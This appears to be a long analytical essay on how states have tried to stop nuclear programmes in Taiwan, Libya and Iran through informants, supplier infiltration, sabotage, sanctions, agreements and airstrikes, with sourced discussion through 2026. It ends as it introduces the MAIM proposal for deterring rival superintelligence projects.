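Taiwan sent Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer, to train at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory in Tennessee. He came home in 1977 with a doctorate, led the work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions, and became the institute's deputy director. The CIA had first telephoned him around 1970 and invited him to lunch, but he declined. He agreed to talk in 1980, passed a lie-detector test, and became a regular informant in 1984. He photographed documents, and every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark in a Taipei safe house to answer questions about the institute's projects.

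Chang says he took seriously China's warning that it would attack if Taiwan got the bomb. According to Taipei Times (2017), he also feared "ambitious politicians" of any party. In BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he dates his doubts to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but by Cheung's account he had been informing for two years by then. He gave these explanations three decades later, so they should be treated with some caution.

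Chang's wife and children left for a holiday in Japan on 8 January 1988, and he flew out the next day on a false passport from the CIA. Farley (2019) writes in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* that American officials believed his information had become specific enough for Taiwan to identify him, and that a trial would embarrass both governments. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) noted that newspapers in Taipei had reported he might have taken confidential blueprints. Chang denies taking any documents. He says the Americans already had the evidence and needed him to corroborate it.

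That corroboration mattered because Taiwan's cover stories had worked for years. David Albright, who wrote a history of the programme, told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. Soon after Chang left, American officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, so they could now confront Taipei with first-hand evidence.

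President Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January 1988. The Reagan administration had feared that General Hau would then try to seize power and order nuclear weapons built, but a civilian, Lee Teng-hui, became president. The administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell, shut down the Canadian reactor and sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons, which Lee signed. Hau thought that a few scientists might carry on unofficially. *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan* quotes his diary: "do we have to kill these scientists before America will be put at ease?"

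This time the United States relied less on promises. American specialists oversaw the dismantling of a secret, unfinished plutonium plant, and 50 lorries filled it with concrete, using most of what the island produced that day. The US National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists State Department papers on shipping Taiwan's heavy water to the United States that May and June. Removing most of the used fuel took a few years. According to the BBC, Taiwan was one or two years from a bomb in 1988, but Burr notes that it had not yet separated any plutonium.

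Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for its defence, for enriched uranium to fuel its power stations, and for imports that its industries needed. Washington could carry out its threat by reducing this support, without using force. But the threat was awkward to carry out, because Taiwan would have had more reason to want a bomb without American protection. Washington's assurance was also imperfect. The United States had withdrawn diplomatic recognition in 1979, and Taiwan's leaders never fully trusted it to guarantee their survival. But compliance at least preserved the protection they had, and Washington had its own reasons to keep China from taking the island.

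Those reasons went beyond safety. Burr found that the Nixon and Ford administrations restrained Taiwan largely because they wanted better relations with Beijing. Farley points out that ending the programme also kept Taiwan dependent on Washington. Lo Chih-cheng, a Taiwanese legislator, called the intervention typical of a hegemonic power, according to the *Taipei Times* article "Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China".

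The same dependence let Americans look inside the programme. They sent inspection teams and kept track of Taiwanese scientists by working with them on permitted research, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes. Few enforcers have such access to a rival. Burr contrasts Taiwan with China in the 1960s, where embargoes and talk of force had not stopped the nuclear programme.

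Taiwanese opinion is still divided over Chang, who has never gone back, although the warrant for his arrest expired in 2000. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls him a traitor and thinks the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from a party that opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven". Su Tzu-yun, of a government-backed defence institute, thinks losing the programme has done little harm, because precision missiles can now destroy a landing force. Albright thinks a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely. Chang decided for everyone in Taiwan without consulting them, as had the authoritarian government that ran the programme.

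### A private supplier

Libya had no protector whose support it could lose, and it bought most of its nuclear programme from a network of private traders. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home in 1975. He used European suppliers to equip Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold to other countries, including Iran and North Korea, through the same contacts. Libya began buying in 1997. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and obtained drawings of a bomb of Chinese design. Estimates of the price start at about $100 million.

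The network divided the work so that few suppliers could tell what they were contributing to. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled orders from Dubai. A Malaysian engineering firm machined the metal parts under the supervision of Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. The firm later told the police that it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa made other equipment.

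Tinner was also working for the CIA. The *New York Times* reported in 2008 that the agency had paid his family as much as $10 million, and that the network had delivered some equipment that American experts had sabotaged. George Tenet, the CIA's director during the operation, later boasted that his officers had been inside Khan's home and facilities.

Governments can arrest some members of a private network and pay others to cooperate, even though the network has no capital city to threaten and no single government can order all its members to stop. Deciding when to act is harder. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, so that it could watch him. If Lubbers is right, the agency passed up a chance to stop Khan before he had sold anything.

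The same dilemma returned after 2000, when American and British intelligence began to understand the Libyan deal. The Butler Review, a British inquiry into weapons intelligence published in 2004, records that the agencies put off closing the network so they could learn its full extent, but by early 2003 thought further delay was dangerous. In the meantime, Libya had received almost two tonnes of uranium gas for its centrifuges, along with the bomb drawings. Earlier arrests would probably have caught a few middlemen and warned the rest, but the agencies could not take back what the network had delivered while they waited.

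The United States could not reach Khan himself without Pakistan's help. In September 2003 Tenet privately showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, copies of centrifuge drawings that Khan had sold, as Musharraf recalls in his memoir. Khan confessed on television the following February. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, kept him under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him. The United States needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan and did not insist on access to Khan.

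The courts were not much harsher. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without trial. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's suppliers, to five and a half years in 2008. The Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence against the Tinners in 2007 at American urging, and a plea bargain in 2012 sent none of them back to prison. Infiltration had conflicted with prosecution, because a full trial would have exposed the CIA's methods. Investigators had also found files of a smaller, more advanced bomb design on the Tinners' computers, and nobody knows how many other copies exist.

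### Why Libya gave up

In March 2003, days before the American-led invasion of Iraq, Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, offered to talk to Britain about his country's weapons. For months the Libyans admitted very little. Meanwhile, the agencies followed a consignment from the Malaysian factory to Dubai and on to the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. In early October the ship's owners agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another container, which reached Libya the following March, and the Libyans then reported it.

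The governments kept the seizure quiet and used it in the talks. Within weeks Libya let American and British experts visit its weapons sites. In November the Americans handed over a disc with a recording of Khan talking to the head of Libya's nuclear programme, according to a 2006 article by Judith Miller in the *Wall Street Journal*. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

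Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war in Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. In September, a spokesman for Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi had said that Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, told Berlusconi by telephone that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. Martin Indyk, who took part in earlier secret talks with Libya, replied that the Libyans had offered to give up their chemical weapons in 1999, long before the invasion. President Clinton's officials had set the offer aside because they first wanted to settle the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Indyk thought that sanctions had persuaded Gaddafi. Libya's oil output was less than half of its 1970 peak, and the industry wanted American equipment and investment.

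Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock compare these explanations in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), starting with the 1980s. President Reagan used sanctions and air strikes to try to change Gaddafi's policies and to bring him down. This largely failed, and the Lockerbie bombing came two years after the air strikes. UN sanctions in the 1990s had mixed results, although Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects in 1999. Success came only with the secret talks that began that year and continued under President George W. Bush.

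Jentleson and Whytock attribute Libya's change in policy to a balance of force and diplomacy, which they say has three conditions. Demands must be proportionate to the pressure behind them, which in Libya's case meant that Washington stopped trying to remove Gaddafi and asked only for changes in policy. Each concession must bring a matching reward, and the threat must be credible. Jentleson and Whytock add that a target's elites can either shield their government from foreign pressure or pass it on, and that by the late 1990s some powerful Libyans wanted the economy reopened.

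This explains why Libya wanted a deal better than it explains the timing. Libya received most of its uranium gas and its bomb drawings after the 1999 talks, so the prospect of normal relations had not been enough to stop the nuclear programme. The seizure made the programme much less promising, because Libya was buying what it could not build and now knew that its supplier had been infiltrated. Without the offer of normal relations, exposure might have led Gaddafi to look for another supplier. The invasion probably added to the pressure, and Kusa's approach is consistent with that, but nobody outside Gaddafi's circle knows how much. The enforcers also had other interests in a settlement. American oil companies wanted their Libyan concessions back, and the Bush administration wanted something to show for the war in Iraq.

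In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and components from Libya to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Many of the centrifuge parts had never been unpacked. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

### The price of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft attacked two days later. NATO then took over the campaign and continued it until the government fell. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as it fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

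Western governments could say they had kept their word. In 2003 they had offered Libya better relations, but they had never promised to stand aside if Gaddafi attacked his own people. He had not fully kept his side of the deal, since the new Libyan authorities found chemical shells he had hidden from inspectors. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will consider what happened to the last one who did. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the same week that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and told his listeners to look at the result.

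These statements are weak evidence that Libya's example changed anybody's plans. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and both governments had reasons to present their programmes as self-defence. Iran still negotiated limits on its programme after 2011, although it insisted on keeping its centrifuges. Gaddafi's equipment might not have saved him, because Libya was years from a bomb in 2003 and short of people who could build one.

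The damage is easier to see in later bargaining. In April 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning the quick removal of equipment in 2004. North Korea took it to mean Gaddafi's death. President Trump and Vice President Pence then turned Bolton's example of a reward for disarming into a threat, both saying that North Korea could end up like Libya if it refused a deal. A North Korean vice foreign minister denounced Pence, and Trump called off his summit with Kim Jong Un, although the two met in June. An enforcer that asks for the same terms now has to offer more, or accept less, because the target doubts that it will be left alone. In April 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, again named Libya as the model, this time for a deal with Iran.

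## Iran: sabotage, sanctions, agreement and open war

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants two months after Netanyahu named Libya as his model for a deal with Iran. Israel and the United States had worked against Iran's programme for about 25 years, at first mostly in secret, then through sanctions and an agreement, and then in secret again. No other target has faced both covert action and open coercion for so long.

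Iran hid its enrichment work until an exile group revealed the plant at Natanz, south of Tehran, in August 2002. It has always said that the programme is peaceful. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until the end of 2003, and that there was no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. For most of the period, as far as anyone could tell, Iran was not building a bomb, so the enforcers were trying to limit its ability to make bomb fuel quickly.

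| | End of 2012 | May 2018 | June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Period that had just ended or was under way** | Covert campaign | Agreement | Collapse of the agreement | Open war |
| **Highest enrichment** | 20% | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| **Enriched uranium** | About 5,100 kg produced so far | About 120 kg | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | Unverified |
| **Centrifuges installed** | About 13,000 | About 6,100 | About 20,000 | Unknown |
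| **Inspectors' access** | Regular visits to declared sites | Daily visits, plus centrifuge workshops and uranium mines | Near-daily visits to declared sites, but no workshops | Bushehr power station only |

The older figures come from the IAEA's quarterly reports, with weights converted to uranium mass and centrifuge totals rounded. The June 2025 stockpile figure comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It is an estimate based partly on the plants' past operating records, because inspectors left when the bombing began.

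### Faulty parts, a computer worm and killings

The covert campaign first targeted Iran's purchases. In 2000 the CIA used a former Soviet nuclear engineer to pass Iran deliberately flawed plans for a bomb component. The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in *State of War* (2006), argued that it might have helped Iran, because the engineer noticed a flaw and hinted at it in his covering letter. CIA witnesses disputed his account at a later trial. In 2006 power supplies bought through Turkey failed at Natanz and wrecked about 50 centrifuges. The head of Iran's atomic agency later said that somebody had tampered with the power supplies.

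Sabotaged parts break machines and force the buyer to test everything it imports. But they also give the buyer a reason to make its own parts, which Iran increasingly did.

Stuxnet, a more ambitious attempt, was a computer worm that got into the control systems at Natanz and made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Singh dates its three waves from June 2009 to April 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged responsibility. It spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian security company identified it in June 2010.

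David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012, from interviews with unnamed officials, that the Iranians at first blamed bad parts or their own staff. They shut down whole groups of machines to look for the cause and fired people. Vićić and colleagues' model predicts this loss of confidence, but the evidence comes from officials who were proud of the operation.

Estimates of the delay vary. A confidential study circulated in American national laboratories put it at one to two years, according to Sanger. Paul Roberts, of the security company Kaspersky, thought it might be five years or more. Ivanka Barzashka, a security researcher whose work Singh summarises, found that the damage was short-lived, that Iran could still install new centrifuges, and that its enrichment capacity grew during the attacks.

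IAEA inspectors counted 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant in mid-2009 and 3,772 in August 2010, a fall of 23 per cent. A plant running 23 per cent below capacity for a year would fall less than three months behind. Natanz probably lost less than that, because the remaining machines worked better and monthly output rose over the period. A delay of one or two years is therefore plausible only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. It might have, because thousands of installed machines stood idle. But Iran's basic centrifuge was an unreliable design that often broke anyway, and nobody can say how many of the idle machines would have run without the worm.

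The killings began in January 2010, when a bomb on a parked motorcycle killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi outside his home in Tehran. Attackers killed three more scientists and engineers over the next two years, two of them with magnetic bombs stuck to their cars. The journalist Ronen Bergman, in *Rise and Kill First* (2018), attributes the campaign to the Mossad and says the agency had a list of 15 targets. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Bergman that the campaign was illegal and that the United States had nothing to do with it. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

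By 2010 Iran had trained too many people for a few killings to stop its nuclear work. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived a car bomb in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic agency three months later. In September 2012 he told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant, built inside a mountain, and that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. He offered no proof. But inspectors' reports named sites and sometimes people, so the killings gave Iran an argument for telling inspectors less.

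Iran also retaliated. In February 2012 a magnetic bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli defence official in New Delhi, and Indian police blamed Iranians. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks that disrupted the websites of 46 financial companies from late 2011. These reprisals were fairly small, but secrecy made them harder for ordinary Americans to understand, since few knew what their government had been doing to Iran.

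The campaign could have served three purposes: slowing the programme, strengthening the enforcers' bargaining position, and persuading Iran to accept limits. It probably slowed the programme a little. Iran had many more centrifuges at the end than at the beginning, and it had begun enriching to 20 per cent, though without sabotage it might have gone further. There is less evidence that the campaign served the other two purposes. Iran did not stop anything in return for an end to the sabotage, and the enforcers would have found it hard to offer that bargain while denying responsibility.

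### What sanctions and the agreement achieved

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges. The sanctions failed to stop the programme, and by late 2013 Iran had about 19,000.

The sanctions did make a deal valuable to Iran. American banking restrictions and a European oil embargo cut Iran's oil exports by about half between 2011 and 2013, and the currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to get the sanctions lifted. By then American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman. The Americans had also dropped their demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and signalled that they could accept a small programme under close inspection. Jentleson and Whytock argue that a similar reduction in American demands helped produce the Libyan settlement.

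An interim agreement froze most of the programme in November 2013. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted these main limits in return for relief from sanctions:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and keep only about 200 kilograms.
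- It would put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and stop enriching uranium at Fordow.
- It would remove the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and fill it with concrete.
- It would let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and apply the additional protocol.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before the end of 2015. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough fuel for one bomb, up from two or three months. No act of sabotage had achieved anything comparable, and the inspectors could check the result.

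An annex to the agreement offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against sabotage. This was an odd promise from Washington a few years after Stuxnet, but it dealt with a real problem, because Iran was giving up most of its centrifuges and had reason to fear that the rest would be sabotaged.

Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, that Iran could keep improving its centrifuges, and that the agreement ignored its missiles and the armed groups it supported. Netanyahu called it "a bad mistake of historic proportions". The complaint about expiry was reasonable, but enforcers who wanted longer limits had to weigh them against a programme with no limits. By 2015 they had tried sabotage for about 15 years.

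The American commitment to the deal was weaker than Iran's. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. He reimposed sanctions, and European companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market.

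In January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole an archive of papers on Iran's old nuclear weapons project. Netanyahu displayed them on television eight days before Trump withdrew from the agreement. The papers strengthened the argument that Iran had lied about its past, but most concerned work before 2004, so they did not show that it was breaking the agreement. They also led inspectors to places where Iran had handled uranium without declaring it, which later became the basis for a finding that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations.

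### More sabotage and more enrichment, 2018–2025

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade, and then gradually exceeded them. A new round of sabotage started in the summer of 2020.

| Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| July 2020: explosion in a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Began building a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
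| November 2020: killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons project | Passed a law within days that ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to limit inspections |
| April 2021: explosion and power cut at Natanz | Began enriching to 60% within a week |
| June 2021: drone attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Kept the IAEA's cameras out of the workshop for about six months |

Israel is widely believed to have carried out all four. Fakhrizadeh's killers used a remote-controlled machine gun, according to Singh. The April 2021 explosion came a week after President Biden's officials began talks in Vienna on restoring the agreement, and some analysts thought it was meant as a warning to Washington.

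Iran also had reasons other than the attacks for the steps that followed them. It had started to expand before the first explosion, and higher enrichment gave it something to trade away in Vienna. The parliament had been considering the law before Fakhrizadeh died. But Rouhani's government opposed the law, and the killing made the law very hard to resist. This supports Singh's argument that attacks strengthen hardliners in the target's government.

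The reduction in inspections lasted longest. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Since then the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has made. An enforcer worried about a secret plant would have given up a good deal of sabotage to regain that access.

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent rose from 2.4 kilograms in May 2021 to about 180 in late 2024 and 441 in June 2025. In mid-2023, while arranging a prisoner exchange with the United States, Iran cut its monthly production by about two-thirds, but it restored the earlier rate at the end of the year. Diplomacy could still affect the programme, although an informal bargain was easy to abandon.

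Civilian use did not explain why Iran had so much highly enriched uranium. But Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Before the war, the IAEA also said it had "no indication" of a systematic programme to produce one, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

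### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next morning, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June. In the first hours, Israeli agents attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones and other weapons they had smuggled into Iran. Israel then released footage of these attacks and publicly boasted of an operation it had spent years preparing in secret. It also openly killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, who had survived the car bomb of 2010.

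Israel could damage Natanz but lacked bombs heavy enough for Fordow. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of America's largest conventional bombs, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex near Isfahan. Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and killed nobody. During the 12 days of fighting, Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and Iran's government reported more than 1,000 Iranian deaths. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

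The strikes hit all of Iran's known working enrichment plants. The IAEA lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including Fordow, two plants at Natanz and several that converted uranium or made fuel. The strikes also damaged the unfinished reactor near Arak. Thirteen other declared facilities were not damaged.

How much time this gained was disputed from the start.

| Who made the estimate | When | Delay |
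|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | 24 June 2025 | A few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Many years |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi | 28 June 2025 | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | 2 July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two |

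Nobody on this list had been inside the damaged plants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had little confidence in its own early assessment. The higher estimates came from governments that had just carried out the attack, and Trump had already declared the programme "obliterated". In August the Pentagon dismissed the agency's director, which probably discouraged other analysts from disagreeing with the president.

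The estimates also measure different things. Replacing thousands of centrifuges and the halls that held them could well take years, but Iran could make fuel for one bomb in a much smaller plant if it had kept enough centrifuges and its uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. According to CNA, Grossi said in November 2025 that the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that a country with Iran's knowledge could rebuild.

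The war immediately reduced what the IAEA could learn about Iran's nuclear programme, because Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July. Grossi negotiated new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of the old UN sanctions. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement the same day.

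### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran resumed talks in February 2026. After a meeting in Geneva, Iran spoke of a "general agreement" on the principle of limits in exchange for sanctions relief, but the sides were still far apart on enrichment, as Bloomberg's *Iran's Diplomatic Window Is Closing, UN Atomic Watchdog Says* reported. The United States and Israel wanted Iran to stop all enrichment, and Iran insisted on keeping some. American forces were gathering in the region throughout the talks. The negotiators met again on 26 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later.

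This time the aims went well beyond the nuclear sites. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Trump said that keeping Iran from a bomb was a main reason for the war, but still insisted that he had obliterated the programme the summer before. Both could be true only if Iran had started to rebuild, or if the concern was the uranium it still had. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports that in December he said he was not actively seeking a change of leadership but would not object to one. Those mixed aims gave Iran little reason to believe giving up its uranium would end the danger.

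The new attacks appear to have done less damage to Iran's nuclear sites than those in 2025, partly because there was less left to hit. According to the IAEA, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Iran also reported several attacks on its Bushehr nuclear power station site, where one damaged structure stood about 350 metres from the reactor.

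Iran retaliated much more widely than it had the year before. It fired missiles and drones across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. Its targets included data centres in the Gulf states. The war also endangered a reactor at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment there, and the station then needed its diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026). The United States blockaded Iran's ports.

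The heaviest fighting ended in April. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war and negotiate the remaining issues. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports Grossi's warning that Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need close checking. Grossi and Tehran disagreed almost at once about when the checks would start. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The preliminary deal later collapsed, partly over shipping in the strait.

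Fighting continued at a lower level. In November, Asharq Al-Awsat relayed an NBC News report that American forces were attacking Iranian targets and Iran was responding almost daily, while neither side announced most of its operations. Washington did acknowledge one strike that month, on a missile site on Qeshm Island, which an American official called self-defence, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). One possible explanation, based on Carson's theory of secrecy, is that staying quiet let both governments keep hitting each other without public pressure to return to full-scale war. Another is that Trump was telling Americans the war was nearly over. Iran also denied responsibility for some attacks, including the drone strike that killed two Italians at a Kuwaiti military site in late November, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

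### The missing uranium

Neither war is known to have destroyed Iran's most important uranium, the 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for about 10 bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had confirmed all but 8 kilograms of it before the bombing. Grossi told AP, in an interview carried by The Korea Herald (*Grossi*), that he thinks roughly 200 kilograms are in tunnels at Isfahan and that there is more at Natanz and Fordow. He calls this a best estimate because his inspectors have not been able to check the seals. A satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, four days before Israel attacked.

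In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked to inspect it. Iran refused because the place had been attacked. In June 2025 Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but Grossi told reporters in April that it had apparently not been hit in either round of strikes. The agency can't tell which account is right, or whether the plant ever held uranium or centrifuges.

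Satellites provide some reassurance. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. This is useful evidence about the large plants but much weaker evidence about small workshops or tunnels, where Iran would be most likely to hide new work.

In November inspectors could still visit only Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel, where they could learn nothing about enrichment. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that they had carried out inspections almost every day before June 2025. The State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said that such a reward could turn inspectors into spies. Grossi had to write to Tehran promising to protect confidential information. Iraq had made the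 same complaint about UNSCOM and had better evidence for it.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The four Western governments behind the referral argued that no safety reason prevented inspectors from returning and that safeguards obligations "are not negotiable", in a statement published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran says nobody can expect normal inspections of sites under threat of attack. In a joint statement, Iran, China and Russia asked for "credible assurances" that the attacks would not recur, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* from Al-Manar, a channel run by Iran's ally Hezbollah.

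Iran's demand for assurance has a real basis, although Iran has legal obligations whatever its enemies do and has used inspections as a bargaining chip for years. Israel attacked in June 2025, two days before scheduled talks, and the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, two days after a meeting. Both attacks also followed critical findings by the IAEA. Heavier threats will not help if Iran's leaders think that negotiating and admitting inspectors is no safer than refusing, as they may well do after these attacks.

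By early December the two sides had stopped moving towards a settlement. Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade "as long as we need", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iranian officials refused to reopen the strait or discuss the nuclear programme until the blockade ended, and threatened to break it by force. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The two sides were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan.

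### Did sabotage buy time for diplomacy?

Defenders of covert action argue that it slowed Iran until sanctions could work and kept Israel from bombing. Sanger's sources said the Americans brought Israel into the Stuxnet operation partly to convince it that there was an alternative to an air strike. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, describes sabotage and sanctions as parts of one package. The dates fit this account, since Stuxnet struck in 2009 and 2010, the harshest sanctions took effect in 2012, and Iran accepted a freeze in 2013.

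Sabotage was probably only part of the reason for this. The heads of Israel's army and the Mossad opposed bombing Iran in 2010, and President Obama pressed Netanyahu not to. Any slowdown was also short. The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz fell slightly between late 2009 and 2011, but Iran's total had more than doubled by late 2013. The extra time helped the enforcers only because they eventually used it to negotiate, and Barzashka argues that false confidence in Stuxnet made negotiation seem less urgent. Her claim is hard to test, but anyone who believed the worm had set Iran back five years had less reason to negotiate quickly.

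Singh doubts that sabotage and sanctions should be combined at all. A country under sanctions can find other trading partners or learn to do without, but attacks can lead it to seek a weapon that would deter further attacks. The evidence from 2020 and 2021 supports his view better than the evidence from 2010, when sabotage accompanied a growing effort to reach a deal. By 2020, the United States had left the deal and Israel opposed a US return, and Iran responded by enriching uranium to higher levels and allowing fewer inspections.

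Singh warned in 2021 that force might lead to a faster programme, a full-scale war, or both. Iran's enrichment accelerated and the war came, but Iran is not known to have built a bomb, even after five years of attacks and with enough uranium for several. Debs and Monteiro's prediction that it would not get one, because a weak state without a protector is too exposed to preventive attack, has held so far. This is only limited reassurance, since the attacks they had in mind have now happened and Iran may still have the uranium.

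The covert campaign directly helped make the war possible. It gave Israel agents inside Iran, knowledge of the sites and the scientists, and stolen papers to support its public case. It also helped drive Iran to the enrichment level that Israel cited as its reason to attack. But other events mattered at least as much. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, whose rockets had been Iran's main means of retaliation, and destroyed many of Iran's best air defences after the two countries began attacking each other openly. Israel could then bomb Iran at much lower risk than in 2010. The American withdrawal from the agreement had already removed the limits that made an attack unnecessary.

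## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja, a colleague at the centre, defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They compared what they expected states to do about superintelligence to the campaign against Iran, whose enrichment plants American bombers had struck three months earlier.

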